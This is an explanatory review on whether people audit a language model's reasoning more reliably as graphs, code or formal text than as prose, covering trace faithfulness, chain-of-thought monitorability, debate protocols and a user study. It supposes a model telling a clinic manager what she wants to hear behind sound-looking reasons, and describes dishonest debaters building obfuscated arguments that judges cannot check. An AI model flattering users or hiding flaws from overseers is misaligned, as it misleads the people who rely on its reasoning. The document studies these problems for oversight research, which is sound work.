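# Can people audit structured reasoning graphs more reliably than prose chains of thought?

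## The forms reasoning can take, and what a reliable audit is

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Many models write out intermediate steps before or alongside their answer, and these steps make up a reasoning trace. The trace is usually a prose chain of thought, which gives the steps one after another in ordinary text. Developers first got models to write this way because it improved the answers. People now also audit the traces, which means reading them to decide whether to accept the reasoning or the answer.

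Prose is hard to audit. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* that when a long solution contains one subtle mistake, the reader has to work through many sentences and mentally rebuild the argument to find it. Many proposals therefore present the same reasoning as a tree, a graph of claims, a program or a formal specification. Whether this helps depends both on whether readers notice the flaws in the steps they are shown and on whether those steps reflect how the model reached its answer. If the steps had little to do with the answer, even a perfect reader would learn little about the model from them.

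People often read something other than the trace itself. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) distinguishes the trace, meaning the text the model generates before its final answer, from the form in which a user sees it. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four layers: the computation inside the model, the raw trace, a processed version such as a provider's summary, and the explanation in the user's interface. Information can be lost between each layer and the next. A summary may omit hedging and backtracking that an auditor would want to see, and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) notes that closed models such as Claude,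 GPT-5 and Gemini return at most a summary through their APIs, so outsiders can't audit the raw traces of those models.

### Chains, trees, maps and formal text

*Demystifying Chains, Trees, and Graphs of Thoughts* (Besta, Memedi and colleagues, 2024) gives a general way to describe the shape of a trace. Each step, whether a statement, a plan or a partial solution, is a node, and a link joins two steps when one depends on the other. Any trace in this form is a reasoning graph. A prose chain of thought is a single path. In a tree, a step can have several continuations, but the branches never rejoin. In more general graphs, a step can also have several parents, so branches can rejoin, as when a model sorts two halves of a list separately and then merges them. Most methods still produce chains. Lim and colleagues sort 25 methods by shape, and even those that start from an explicit plan or break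 the problem into subproblems are mostly chains with headings.

Links mean different things in different graphs, and an auditor needs to know which meaning applies. In Tree of Thoughts, a method that searches over partial solutions, the branches are alternative attempts at the problem. Besta and colleagues also allow a link from a draft paragraph to its revised version. Liu, Fu and Wu (2026) define links more strictly in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*. In their graphs, a link from one step to another means that answering the second directly requires the answer to the first. If step 1 matters to the conclusion only through step 2, a direct link from step 1 to the conclusion is an error, which they call a shortcut. An auditor who thinks a link shows support when it only shows order will accept unsupported steps.

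An argument map is a reasoning graph whose links always mean support or objection. Philosophy teachers developed its conventions long before language models, and Davies, Barnett and van Gelder set them out in *Using Computer-Aided Argument Mapping to Teach Reasoning*. The conclusion sits at the top, with the reasons for it underneath. Premises that support a claim only in combination share one envelope. An intermediate conclusion rests on premises below it and supports a claim above it. Lines replace words such as "so" and "because", because no reasoning should take place inside a box. If an objection defeats one premise, the reader can see which reason fails with it and which reasons still stand. Mapping software does not check whether the argument is valid, or even whether the boxes contain proper claims.

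Programs and formal languages have exact rules of meaning, so a machine can check or execute what the model wrote. Amonkar and colleagues distinguish imperative programs, which give the steps for finding a solution, from declarative ones, which define what counts as a solution and leave the search to a separate solver. A formal specification is declarative because it defines what must hold. A formal proof adds the steps from assumptions to conclusion, each in a form that a proof checker can accept or reject.

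### One argument, several forms

Suppose a clinic asks a model whether its generator can keep a vaccine fridge cold through a power cut. The model writes:

> The tank holds 60 litres, of which 20 must stay in reserve for the water pump. That leaves 40 litres for the fridge. The generator burns 5 litres an hour, so a tank of 60 litres runs it for 12 hours. The power cut will last 10 hours. Since 12 is more than 10, the vaccines stay cold throughout.

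The third sentence contains the error. It divides the whole tank by the burn rate, although the previous sentence set 20 litres aside. The right figure is 8 hours, so the vaccines spoil. A quick reader could miss this because the division is correct and each sentence leads smoothly into the next. To catch the mistake, a reader has to remember the 40 litres that remain and notice that the calculation doesn't use that figure, which is much harder when the two steps are three hundred steps apart than when they are in adjacent sentences.

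As an argument map, with each claim resting on those indented beneath it, the same reasoning looks like this:

```
The vaccines stay cold through the power cut
├── The generator can run for 12 hours
│   ├── The tank holds 60 litres
│   └── The generator burns 5 litres an hour
└── The power cut lasts 10 hours

40 litres are left for the fridge
├── The tank holds 60 litres
└── 20 litres must stay in reserve
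```

In the map, the 40 litres stand apart and support nothing, so a reader can spot the oddity before doing any arithmetic. (The tank appears twice only because this drawing is a tree. A graph would show it once, with two links leading out.) But the map loses the order in which the model wrote its steps. It also leaves out the division, which the mapping convention moves from the box to the line, so the reader has to redo it.

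In Python the trace shrinks to four lines:

```
tank, reserve, burn, cut = 60, 20, 5, 10
available = tank - reserve
hours = tank / burn
print(hours >= cut)
```

The program shows which number was used in the division, and a routine check for unused variables would flag `available`. But the program runs without errors and prints `True`, which a hurried reader may take as confirmation. It also omits the units and the reason for the reserve, so someone who did not know about the water pump could "fix" the program by deleting the second line.

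A formal specification of the question is `(tank - reserve) / burn >= cut`. With the clinic's numbers it is false, so the model's answer is wrong. The specification contains no steps, so it doesn't show where the model went wrong. A formal proof would, because a proof checker given the running time as `available / burn` would reject the step that sets it to 12. Both depend on somebody having written the condition correctly. If the specification omits `reserve`, the wrong answer passes every mechanical test, because the tests assume the specification is correct. None of these forms reveals an unwritten assumption, such as that 5 litres an hour is the burn rate with the fridge running.

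### Native structure and converted graphs

The map above is a converted graph, made from text that already existed, in this case the finished paragraph. A second model usually does the conversion. Structure is native when the model had to produce it while reasoning, for example by filling in sub-questions and their dependencies before answering. The two can look identical on screen.

Some methods of converting prose into a graph are crude. *Vis-CoT* (2025), a system by Pather, Krasniqi and colleagues that turns prose traces into editable graphs, converts an ordinary linear trace into a chain by linking each step to the next, and can use keyword matching or a classifier to decide which steps count as premises. Linking the steps of the clinic's paragraph in this way would show the generator's running time as support for the length of the power cut. More careful methods have a model infer the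 links. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) includes a prompt that asks the model to list the facts and earlier steps that each step directly uses, with a confidence score for each. The score is 1.0 where the text plainly applies a premise and lower where the link is only implied, and anything below 0.3 is left out. If an interface then draws all the links alike, an auditor can't tell which are in the text and which are guesses.

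A capable converter can damage an audit more than a crude one. It might well link the claim that 40 litres are left for the fridge to the 12-hour running time, since the running time should depend on it. The claim then no longer appears unconnected in the graph. The error looks like a slip in division, 40 over 5 giving 12, and a reader who checks only the graph's structure will find it complete. Liu, Fu and Wu list what can go wrong in a generated graph: missing steps, wrong dependencies, shortcuts, wrong intermediate answers, and evidence that does not support its step. If the converter introduced the fault, the auditor will reject reasoning that was sound in the original. Anyone auditing a converted graph therefore needs access to the source text.

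Conversion is the right choice for testing displays because it keeps the content fixed while the display changes. Zhou and colleagues, for example, tag the facts, steps, formulas and calculations in a finished solution, then render the same tags as text, pseudo-code or a diagram. This method cannot show what happens when a model has to reason in the structured form from the start.

Native structure removes the converter's mistakes, but a model may still work out the whole answer in prose before it writes the program. Amonkar and colleagues call a program hard-coded when it prints an answer that it does not compute. In the clinic example, such a program would be a single line printing `True`. Less blatant versions compute something but build in decisions already made in the prose, or arrange the search to produce the answer already reached. Handing the program to a solver connects the structure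 to the answer more firmly. In *Logic-LM* (2023), a model translates the problem into symbolic language and a deterministic solver derives the answer. The reasoning is therefore faithful as long as the translation is correct, which is a large assumption that the auditor has to check.

### Four audit tasks

"Checking the reasoning" can mean at least four jobs. The auditor may want to know whether the answer is right, whether the trace contains a flawed step, which step is flawed, or whether the stated reasons are the real ones. An auditor can succeed at one of these and fail at another. If the clinic's power cut lasted seven hours instead of ten, the answer "yes" would be correct, because 8 hours of fuel would be enough, but the third sentence would still be wrong. An auditor who knows the right answer from another source can judge the trace's answer without reading the reasoning.

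Naming the faulty step is called localisation. It needs a rule for which step to name, because one error can cause others. In the clinic example, the last sentence is false only because the third is. *Graph of Verification* (2025) uses a common rule, which numbers the paragraphs from 0 and returns the number of the earliest one with an error, or −1 if there is none. If each sentence of the clinic example counts as a paragraph, the rule returns 2. A graph may have no single earliest error, since two branches can fail independently. The natural equivalent is a step that fails even though every step it depends on is sound.

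Noticing that the stated reasons are not the real ones is a different task. Suppose that in a corrected trace, 40 litres of fuel last 8 hours, the power cut lasts seven, and the answer is "yes". Every step holds. But suppose also that the clinic's manager had written in the question that she was sure the fridge would be fine, and that the model would have answered "yes" to her whatever the fuel figures were. An auditor who relies on this trace to predict the model's next answer will get it wrong. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) treats the validity of a trace and its faithfulness as separate things to establish.

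Faithfulness is how far the trace reflects what actually determined the answer. Legibility is how easily a reader can follow and check what is written. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores legibility from 0, for gibberish or the wrong language, to 4, for text that is easy to follow throughout. It states that confused or mistaken reasoning can still score well; the clinic's paragraph, for example, is highly legible but wrong. The paper also scores coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the steps a person would need to reach the same answer. The older literature on explaining models drew a similar distinction between plausibility, or how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the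 worst case.

A reasoning graph is especially easy to mistake for a record of what the model relied on, because its arrows look like a wiring diagram of the model. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, define two sets of dependencies for the same trace. The first links each step to a minimal set of earlier steps from which a reader could derive it. The second records how far the model relied on each earlier step in producing the later one. An argument map shows only the first, and faithfulness in their sense is the agreement between the two. Readers may also be unable to tell from the text alone how much a step mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure a step's importance by how much it changes the model's chance of ending at its answer. Two sentences that announce a re-check can read almost alike even though only one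 of them changes that chance. Finding out what the model relied on requires tests on the model itself, such as altering a step and checking whether the answer changes.

### Measuring how well an audit works

Detection is measured by the hit rate, which is the share of flawed traces that the auditor marks as flawed, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound traces marked as flawed. Neither rate means much alone, since an auditor who marks every trace as flawed has a perfect hit rate. A format that makes auditors more suspicious will raise both rates without making them better at telling flawed traces from sound ones.

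Localisation, or naming the step that contains the error, is scored separately from detection, and the score depends on the denominator. If readers flag 85 of 100 flawed traces and name the right step in 68, they locate 68% of all the errors and 80% of those they detected. Guessing can also raise the score, since a blind guess in a five-step trace is right one time in five.

Over-trust means following the model when its answer is wrong, and under-trust means rejecting its answer when it is right. Both concern the answer, while hits and false alarms concern the trace, so a reader can score a hit and still under-trust the model. This happens in the seven-hour version of the clinic's problem when a reader spots the bad division and therefore rejects the answer "yes", which is correct.

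How useful a flag is also depends on how common flaws are. Take 10,000 traces of which 1% are flawed, and an auditor with a hit rate of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 10%:

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed traces | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Sound traces | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,075 | 8,925 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,075 flagged traces, 85 are flawed, or about 8%. In general, if a share *p* of traces is flawed and the auditor has a hit rate *h* and a false-alarm rate *f*, the proportion of flags that are correct is *hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). Overall accuracy is misleading here because this auditor judges about 90% of the traces correctly, while someone who accepted every trace unread would be right 99% of the time and catch no flaws.

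In an experiment where half the traces are flawed, 89% of the same auditor's flags would be correct. If only 1% are flawed, a perfect hit rate would raise the share of correct flags only from 8% to 9%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 10% to 1%, with the hit rate still at 85%, would raise it to 46%.

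## What theory predicts about diagrams and checking

The clinic's argument map made the same claims as the paragraph, but a reader could spot the stray 40 litres much sooner in the map. Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, offer the standard explanation of such differences. They call two displays informationally equivalent if a reader could work out everything in either one from the other. The displays are computationally equivalent only if the reader could also draw the same conclusions about as quickly and easily from both. A text and a diagram can therefore hold the same information but differ greatly in how much effort it takes to use.

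Larkin and Simon divide the effort of using a text or diagram into search (finding the items needed for the next step), recognition (noticing that they fit a known rule) and inference (drawing the conclusion). A text presents items in a single sequence, so a reader who needs two of them may have to read through everything in between. A diagram arranges items by their position on the page, so items needed for the same step can be side by side.

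### Searching a list and searching a diagram

Larkin and Simon's main example is a physics problem in which two weights hang from ropes that run over three pulleys. The task is to find how heavy the second weight must be to balance the first. The solution takes seven steps, and they count the work for two imaginary solvers who know the same rules of physics. One reads line by line through a list of 25 facts and has to look at 138 items. The other uses a diagram, moving from each rope or pulley to its neighbour, and does almost no searching.

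Two of the seven steps account for 56 of the 138 items, because both depend on something being absent. The tension in a rope follows from a weight only if no other rope holds that weight. A solver working from a list has to read to the end to be sure of this, but one working from a diagram only has to glance at the weight. This advantage does not carry over to reasoning graphs, because a pulley diagram shows every rope, while a reasoning graph shows only the premises that somebody wrote down. A reader who sees nothing beneath a claim therefore can't conclude that the claim needed no further premises.

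Recognition matters more in their second example, a geometry proof about two lines that cross a pair of parallel lines. The problem never mentions most of the angles, but anyone who draws the figure sees them at once. An unconnected claim in an argument map is similarly easy to spot. The figure hardly changes inference, since the proof takes four steps of inference with or without it, just as the clinic's map still left the reader to do the division.

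The figure of 138 items is for an idealised searcher, but real readers remember some of what they have read. The two examples also involve solving a problem, not checking someone else's solution. Larkin and Simon add that diagrams help only people who know how to use them. A strong chess player sees an open file, a column with no pieces in it, where a beginner sees separate empty squares. Drawing something also doesn't guarantee that related items end up together. Physics students learn to draw all the forces on one object in one diagram, and beginners often put a force in the wrong one. In *External Cognition*, Scaife and Rogers quote a 1992 complaint that nobody had a clear idea of the mental processes by which pictures help people understand text. They extend the complaint to graphics in learning and problem-solving generally.

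The argument also depends on the graph and the prose containing the same information, which is often not the case when the graph is converted from prose. If the prose leaves dependencies between steps implicit and the converter draws them, the graph contains more information than the prose. Any improvement might then come from the added links rather than the graph layout. A fairer comparison would use prose with explicit references to earlier steps, such as "from steps 3 and 7".

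### Matching the display to the task

Iris Vessey proposed cognitive fit theory in 1991 to explain why experiments comparing tables and graphs had conflicting results. In her theory, a display helps when its form matches the task, so tables suit finding exact values and graphs suit seeing relationships. Auditing includes both kinds of task, so the theory does not predict whether graphs are better for auditing overall. Checking whether 60 divided by 5 is 12 requires only reading the numbers, while checking whether the running time was calculated from the right amount of fuel requires tracing a dependency. A graph should have an advantage only for the second check.

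In *Model Comprehension for Security Risk Assessment*, Labunets, Massacci and colleagues measure how much tracing a question requires by adding up the pieces of information it mentions, the relationships the reader has to follow and the judgements the reader has to make. A question about the highest consequence that either of two named attackers could cause for a named asset scores six, from three pieces of information, two relationships and one judgement. Without a measure like this, set in advance, "fit" can explain any result after the fact. When tables beat graphs in their experiments, Labunets and colleagues extended the theory, arguing that a table can also show relationships that run along a line. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *GRAPHIONALE*, likewise attributed the mixed effects of their reasoning graphs to how well the format matched the problem.

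Working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about, is another reason to expect graphs to help. In the pulley problem, the solver with the list has to remember a tension while looking for the next fact, and a link on the page removes that need. But visual working memory is also small. Wang and colleagues cite a limit of roughly four to seven chunks, a chunk being a group of items that a person handles as one. A graph of 60 nodes far exceeds this, and a reader who has to scroll across it must once more carry claims in memory from one place to another. Grouping nodes and folding away branches may help, though a folded branch can also hide an error.

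### Local checking in numbers

Suppose a prose trace has 20 steps, with no indication of which steps depend on which. Any later step could depend on any earlier one, so the reader has 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs to consider. In a graph where each step has two incoming links, the reader has about 40 links to check. The gap widens with length because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of steps, while the number of links grows linearly. At 300 steps, there are 44,850 pairs and about 600 links.

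Readers don't compare all 190 pairs, since words such as "so" and "therefore" usually point to the sentence just before. But if a step follows only from two earlier steps taken together, the reader of a 20-step trace has 1,140 possible combinations of a step and two predecessors to choose from. The graph replaces this choice with one question per step, which is whether the two premises shown support the claim. If all the starting premises are true and every step follows from the claims beneath it, the conclusion is true, so the reader never has to hold the whole argument in mind.

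All this depends on the links being right. If 3% of links are wrong, a graph with 40 links contains 1.2 wrong links on average and, if errors are independent, has about a 70% chance of containing at least one. For a 95% chance that all 40 are right, the error rate per link would have to be about 0.13%.

A careful reader can see an incorrect link and may notice that the claim doesn't follow from it. An omitted link is harder to notice because it is among the 150 pairs the graph leaves unconnected, and the reader relies on the graph to rule those pairs out. A missing premise, such as the clinic's unwritten assumption about the burn rate, is harder still to notice because it has no node to inspect. The reader could find it only by asking what else would have to be true, and a tidy graph with every box connected gives them little reason to ask.

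### When checking is cheaper than redoing the work

People also have to want to check. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the model's answer. They count decisions as improved only if the person and model together do better than either would alone. Of the 29 combinations of study and task they tabulate, five had explanations that made verification possible, and those five show a clear gain. Three others show a gain, but people also achieved it with the model's answer and confidence score alone. The remaining 21 show no gain. Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification, so the table is more an illustration of their theory than a test of it.

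If a model says that a maze has a way out and draws the path, anyone can check whether the line crosses a wall in far less time than it takes to solve the maze. But a bad path doesn't show that the maze has no way out. Reasoning graphs have the same limitation. An auditor can accept the conclusion of a sound graph, but an error in the graph doesn't show that the conclusion is false, so the auditor then has to solve the problem from scratch. Even so, a poor model would be useful if people could verify its answers perfectly. For example, suppose a person who is right 50% of the time works with a model that is right 10% of the time. If the person can always tell when the model is right, the pair will be right 55% of the time.

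Fok and Weld also argue that, for decisions about individual answers, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether it allows verification. For example, a path through a maze is worth checking however the model found it. They accept that faithful explanations may be useful for debugging a model or predicting how it will behave elsewhere.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats reliance as a choice between doing the task alone, checking the model's work and accepting its answer, based on the effort each takes. Suppose the model is wrong 5% of the time, an unnoticed error wastes 100 minutes, and doing the task alone takes 20. Accepting every answer loses an average of 5 minutes per task. If a check takes 6 minutes and catches every error, checking takes an average of 7 minutes, including 1 minute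 for redoing the tasks the model got wrong, so a sensible person doesn't check. If a better display cuts the check to 2 minutes, the average falls to 3 and checking becomes worthwhile.

They tested the idea in five studies with 731 participants, who solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people who saw an explanation followed wrong answers as often as people who saw only the answer. On harder mazes, the explanation reduced over-trust, and it did so more when it was easier to understand. A larger bonus for correct answers also reduced over-trust. The researchers suggest that many earlier studies found no benefit because reading the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. Mazes suit the theory unusually well, however, because anyone can see whether a path crosses a wall. Checking a link between two claims about law or medicine may require knowledge that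 the auditor lacks and that a diagram's layout can't provide.

### Arguments in which no one can find the flaw

Even a willing and competent checker may fail if the argument is large enough. The evidence comes from work on debate, a proposed method for supervising AI systems in which two systems argue about an answer and a person judges. The debaters break a claim into sub-claims, pick one to dispute, and repeat this until the dispute is small enough for the judge to settle. Researchers hoped that a judge could trust a huge tree of reasoning after seeing a single path through it, because an honest debater would always steer the dispute towards the flaw.

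In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported experiments with human debaters and judges that undermined this hope. On physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that the honest opponent could not locate. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but only a few steps are flawed and the argument tree is too large to search. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being the flawed one. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is sound, and the judge can't tell the two situations apart.

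Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known to be a product of smaller primes, although nobody has published the factors. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one claim is false, but nobody can tell which without finding out where the factors lie. Splitting the ranges further leads to the same difficulty, and almost every small range the judge examines will contain no factor. Barnes and Christiano concede that a judge might learn to distrust this pattern, but their physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones. In those, the debater repeatedly argued from a relevant sub-claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and had about an even chance of being true if the answer were wrong. The debater can do this without knowing where the falsehoods are.

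Honest arguments were also large. Two honest trees had already reached around 30 nodes with less than half of each expanded, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of an end point to side with the honest debater. Even that may not be enough. If an argument depends on 30 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 74%.

This limits the pair-counting argument. A graph makes each check local, but someone still has to make all the checks or know where to look. An auditor can read every node of a 30-node graph, but in a 30,000-node graph with one flaw, a hundred random checks would have a 1 in 300 chance of finding it. The experiments involved people who were trying to mislead, and it is an open question how often a model would produce such arguments without being trained to win.

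### Replies and what they assume

The simplest remedy is to require the complete argument. In doubly-efficient debate, a protocol from 2024, the debater has to write it out in steps that a person could judge. This leaves no unwritten steps where an error could be hidden, but the argument the debater has to produce may be enormous.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the shortcut but changes the opponent's job. A prover breaks the claim into sub-claims, and an estimator gives the probability that each is true without having to find the flaw. The prover then picks a sub-claim, claims its estimate is too high or too low, and earns a reward in proportion to the error. The process repeats on that sub-claim, and a person judges the last one directly. Suppose one of ten sub-claims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator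 gives each a 10% chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true one, where the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points, and if the same thing happens a level down, the error shrinks to 1 point. Obfuscation no longer helps the prover, who can't point to a serious mistake in the estimates.

However, the estimator can also defeat some correct arguments by doubting every sub-claim a little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee a win for an honest prover only if the argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε for some small ρ. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, and the claim is that a majority do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to fail before the majority changed, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all of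 *q* sub-claims to be true, ρ equals *q*, so small doubts about each sub-claim can add up to a large doubt about the conclusion.

The guarantee also requires that the honest prover can answer every sub-claim and that the person's final judgements are correct. The estimator's work grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims per step, so that number has to stay small. The guarantee holds only on average over questions, so the outcome on any one question can be wrong. Three of the paper's authors later found and corrected an error in how an earlier version of the proof defined stability.

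*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) removes the restriction to averages for the same class of problems. The opponent can win outright by showing that an argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise the opponent picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues there. If the original claim is false, each level gives at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking a false sub-claim. For example, a claim might rest on a majority of 99 sub-claims, each of which rests on a majority of 99 others, and the debater says that two-thirds of each 99 hold. This argument has 9,801 end points, but 47 runs of the debate, with one human judgement each, are enough for a 95% chance of catching a false claim.

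They also proved that no protocol that learns about the end points only from human judgements can do substantially better. The result is discouraging for deductive reasoning, where every step usually has to hold. If a conclusion needs ten sub-claims and each of those needs ten more, a checker who wants to be right 95% of the time has to obtain at least 90 of the 100 judgements, even with an honest assistant and a view of the whole tree, so spot checks are not enough. The bound assumes the worst possible placement of the flaw, though, and an auditor who knows where models usually go wrong may do better on ordinary traces. For mathematical sub-claims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a proof checker, which can inspect every step.

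### Predictions that experiments can test

These theories differ about when a graph should help, and the differences show up in particular kinds of error and task:

| Consideration | A graph should help most when | It should help little, or do harm, when |
|---|---|---|
| Search cost | a step uses the wrong result from much earlier | the slip is inside one step, such as a bad division |
| Cognitive fit | the auditor has to trace what depends on what | the auditor has to look up a value or weigh the wording |
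| Working memory | the relevant part fits in one view | the reader has to scroll between distant nodes |
| Quality of links | the links are right and the premises complete | a premise is missing or the converter has "repaired" an error |
| Verification cost | the task is hard to redo and the graph is quick to check | redoing the task takes about as long as reading the graph |
| Obfuscation | the conclusion survives a few bad steps | it needs every one of a great many steps |

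The predictions conflict most directly about the effect of length. Searching takes more effort with every added step, so the advantage of a graph over prose should grow with length. But because memory is limited, that advantage should shrink again once the graph no longer fits in one view. An experiment could separate these effects by varying the length of the trace and the distance between an error and the step it contradicts, while keeping the problems equally difficult.

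Prose that refers to earlier steps by number would test whether the benefit of a graph comes from stating the dependencies or from drawing them. If it comes from stating them, readers should check the numbered prose nearly as well as a graph. If layout matters, they should do worse with the prose, especially on errors they could recognise by shape in a graph, such as an unconnected claim.

To test whether a graph helps by making answers easier to check, an experimenter has to record over-trust and under-trust separately. If it does help this way, people should reject more of the model's wrong answers without rejecting more of its right ones. If the graph only looks more convincing, they will accept more of both.

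## Experiments that show the same model reasoning as a graph and as text

In two controlled experiments, people saw the same model reasoning as either a graph or text. In one, students checked worked solutions to school maths problems, and the group with graphs found the most errors. In the other, adults solved puzzles using a model's argument, and graphs helped them with puzzles presented in words but hindered them with puzzles presented in pictures. Both experiments changed more than the layout, so it isn't obvious how much of either result comes from the graph.

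### School maths in four formats

Zhou and colleagues recruited 129 undergraduates at two American universities and excluded four who finished unusually quickly or slowly. Each of the other 125 read ten explanations, all in the same format. They marked each one correct or incorrect and, if incorrect, typed in the step with the error. The problems came from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, and each explanation had between four and seven steps.

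The plain format gave the steps as ordinary paragraphs. The interactive text format split them into separate blocks. The code format had one commented line per step and a panel showing the current value of each variable. The graph format drew the steps as nodes, with links running from left to right and some text underneath. Unlike the plain format, all three interactive formats also had a short summary of the problem, a colour for each variable, and buttons for stepping forwards and back.

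One of their examples asks for the area of a bathroom that is 10 tiles wide and 20 tiles long, with 6-inch tiles. The graph starts from a width of 60 inches and a length of 120 inches. Arrows marked "÷12" lead from these to 5 feet and 10 feet, which join at an area of 50 square feet. If the solution had converted only the width, the missing arrow would stand out in the graph, while a reader of the text would have to notice a missing sentence. But this graph leaves out the step from tiles to inches, so an error there would show only as a wrong starting value.

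The flawed explanations came from a dataset in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which used GPT-4 to rewrite correct solutions so that each contained one error in one step. The nine types of error include bad arithmetic, a wrong unit conversion, a missing step and a step that contradicts an earlier one. Three people checked a sample of 180 and found that 92.5% met the specification, so a few of the errors that students saw may have been mislabelled or in the wrong place. Each student saw one explanation with each type of error and one correct explanation.

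| Format | Explanations judged correctly | Faulty step named correctly | Average time per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

All three interactive formats beat plain text on both kinds of accuracy. The effect size for the graph means that a random student using graphs judged more explanations correctly than a random student using plain text about three times in four, counting ties as half. The evidence for interactive text was weaker, only just reaching significance (p = 0.047). No two formats differed reliably in time, which is unsurprising because individual times varied by around 40 seconds either side of the average.

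### How much of the gain comes from the graph

When judging explanations, students with graphs scored 12.1 points higher than students with plain text, and students with interactive text, which has no graph, scored 7.1 points higher. For naming the faulty step, the gains were 19.1 and 13.2 points. The study's best estimate is therefore that a graph adds 5 or 6 points over text that has the same summary, colours and buttons.

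The three interactive formats did not differ significantly in how well students judged the explanations. With only about 31 students per format, the study was too small to tell whether the graph had a real advantage of 5 points or none.

Zhou and colleagues give some of the credit to the step controls and problem summaries, because these let students concentrate on the relevant steps. The study can't show which feature mattered, since every interactive format had all of them. Some evidence from a fact-verification task suggests that presentation alone may not do much. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that how a model's rationale was presented had no significant effect, while the rationale's reliability mattered more. An experiment that added the summary, colours and buttons to plain text one at a time would show which of them matter for maths.

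The study found no significant difference between formats for any of the nine error types. But each student saw each type only once, so each comparison used about 31 answers per format, too few to test the prediction that graphs help most with errors involving two distant steps.

The explanations also had seven steps at most. Searching through so little text takes little effort, so school problems are a poor test of whether a graph reduces that effort.

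Undergraduates can also solve problems like these themselves, so a student can compare answers and mark an explanation wrong without having followed its reasoning. Zhou and colleagues reply that their participants were acting as reviewers, much as a programmer reviews a colleague's code, and that reviewing is a different skill from solving. That is fair, but someone auditing a long legal or scientific argument can't redo the work in a minute, as a reviewer of these problems might. Asking participants to name the faulty step is a better test here because they have to read the explanation to do it.

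### When nine explanations in ten are wrong

Nine of every ten explanations contained an error, so a student who always answered "incorrect" would have scored 90%, higher than the average score of any of the four groups. Zhou and colleagues chose this mix so that each student could see every type of error in one sitting. A balanced set would have needed 18 explanations, which they worried would tire students.

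In such a test, a format that just makes people more suspicious will raise their scores. The published averages limit how much of the result suspicion can explain. Students with graphs scored 85.6%, which means they caught 84% of the errors if they never rejected the sound explanation and 95% if they always did. The same calculation for plain text gives 71% to 82%. The ranges don't overlap, so the students with graphs caught more errors, by between 2 and 25 percentage points.

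The averages don't show whether those students also rejected more sound reasoning. Each student saw one sound explanation, which gives about 31 judgements per format. If six of the 31 were false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 36%. That range is too wide to help anyone auditing a model that is usually right.

Suspicion helps students much less with locating an error than with detecting one. A student who rejected every explanation and guessed at the faulty step would be right between one time in seven and one time in four, far below the 66% that students managed with plain text. The 85.2% for graphs could be a share of all flawed explanations or only of those that students flagged. In the first case, students who noticed an error nearly always knew where it was, and the two averages together would imply that they also rejected at least a tenth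 of the sound explanations. In the second case, the figure leaves out every error they missed. On either reading, students scored 19 points lower with plain text.

Li and colleagues tested a late 2023 version of GPT-4 on their flawed GSM8K solutions, and it named the faulty step in 84% of them, doing about as well as the students with graphs. The comparison is loose, because GPT-4 had also written the errors and the students saw only part of the dataset. Still, an auditor could ask a model to look for errors of this kind.

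The paper also reports the same result, H(3) = 13.12 with p = 0.004, for judging explanations, naming the faulty step and response time. H measures how far the groups differ once all the scores are put in rank order, and three different outcomes are very unlikely to produce the same value to two decimal places, so at least two of the three are almost certainly copying errors. The result for response time is the most misleading, because it suggests an overall effect that none of the comparisons between pairs of formats supports. The evidence for the interactive formats comes from the pairwise tests for the two kinds of accuracy, which have separate values.

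### Designing a graph with its readers

Wang and colleagues built Graphionale, a system that presents a model's argument as an argument map. They first asked ten daily users of language models, most of them research scientists, what they would want from such a map. Each participant read explanations of a model's answers to two common-sense questions, first as text and then as a graph, and sketched how they would improve the graph.

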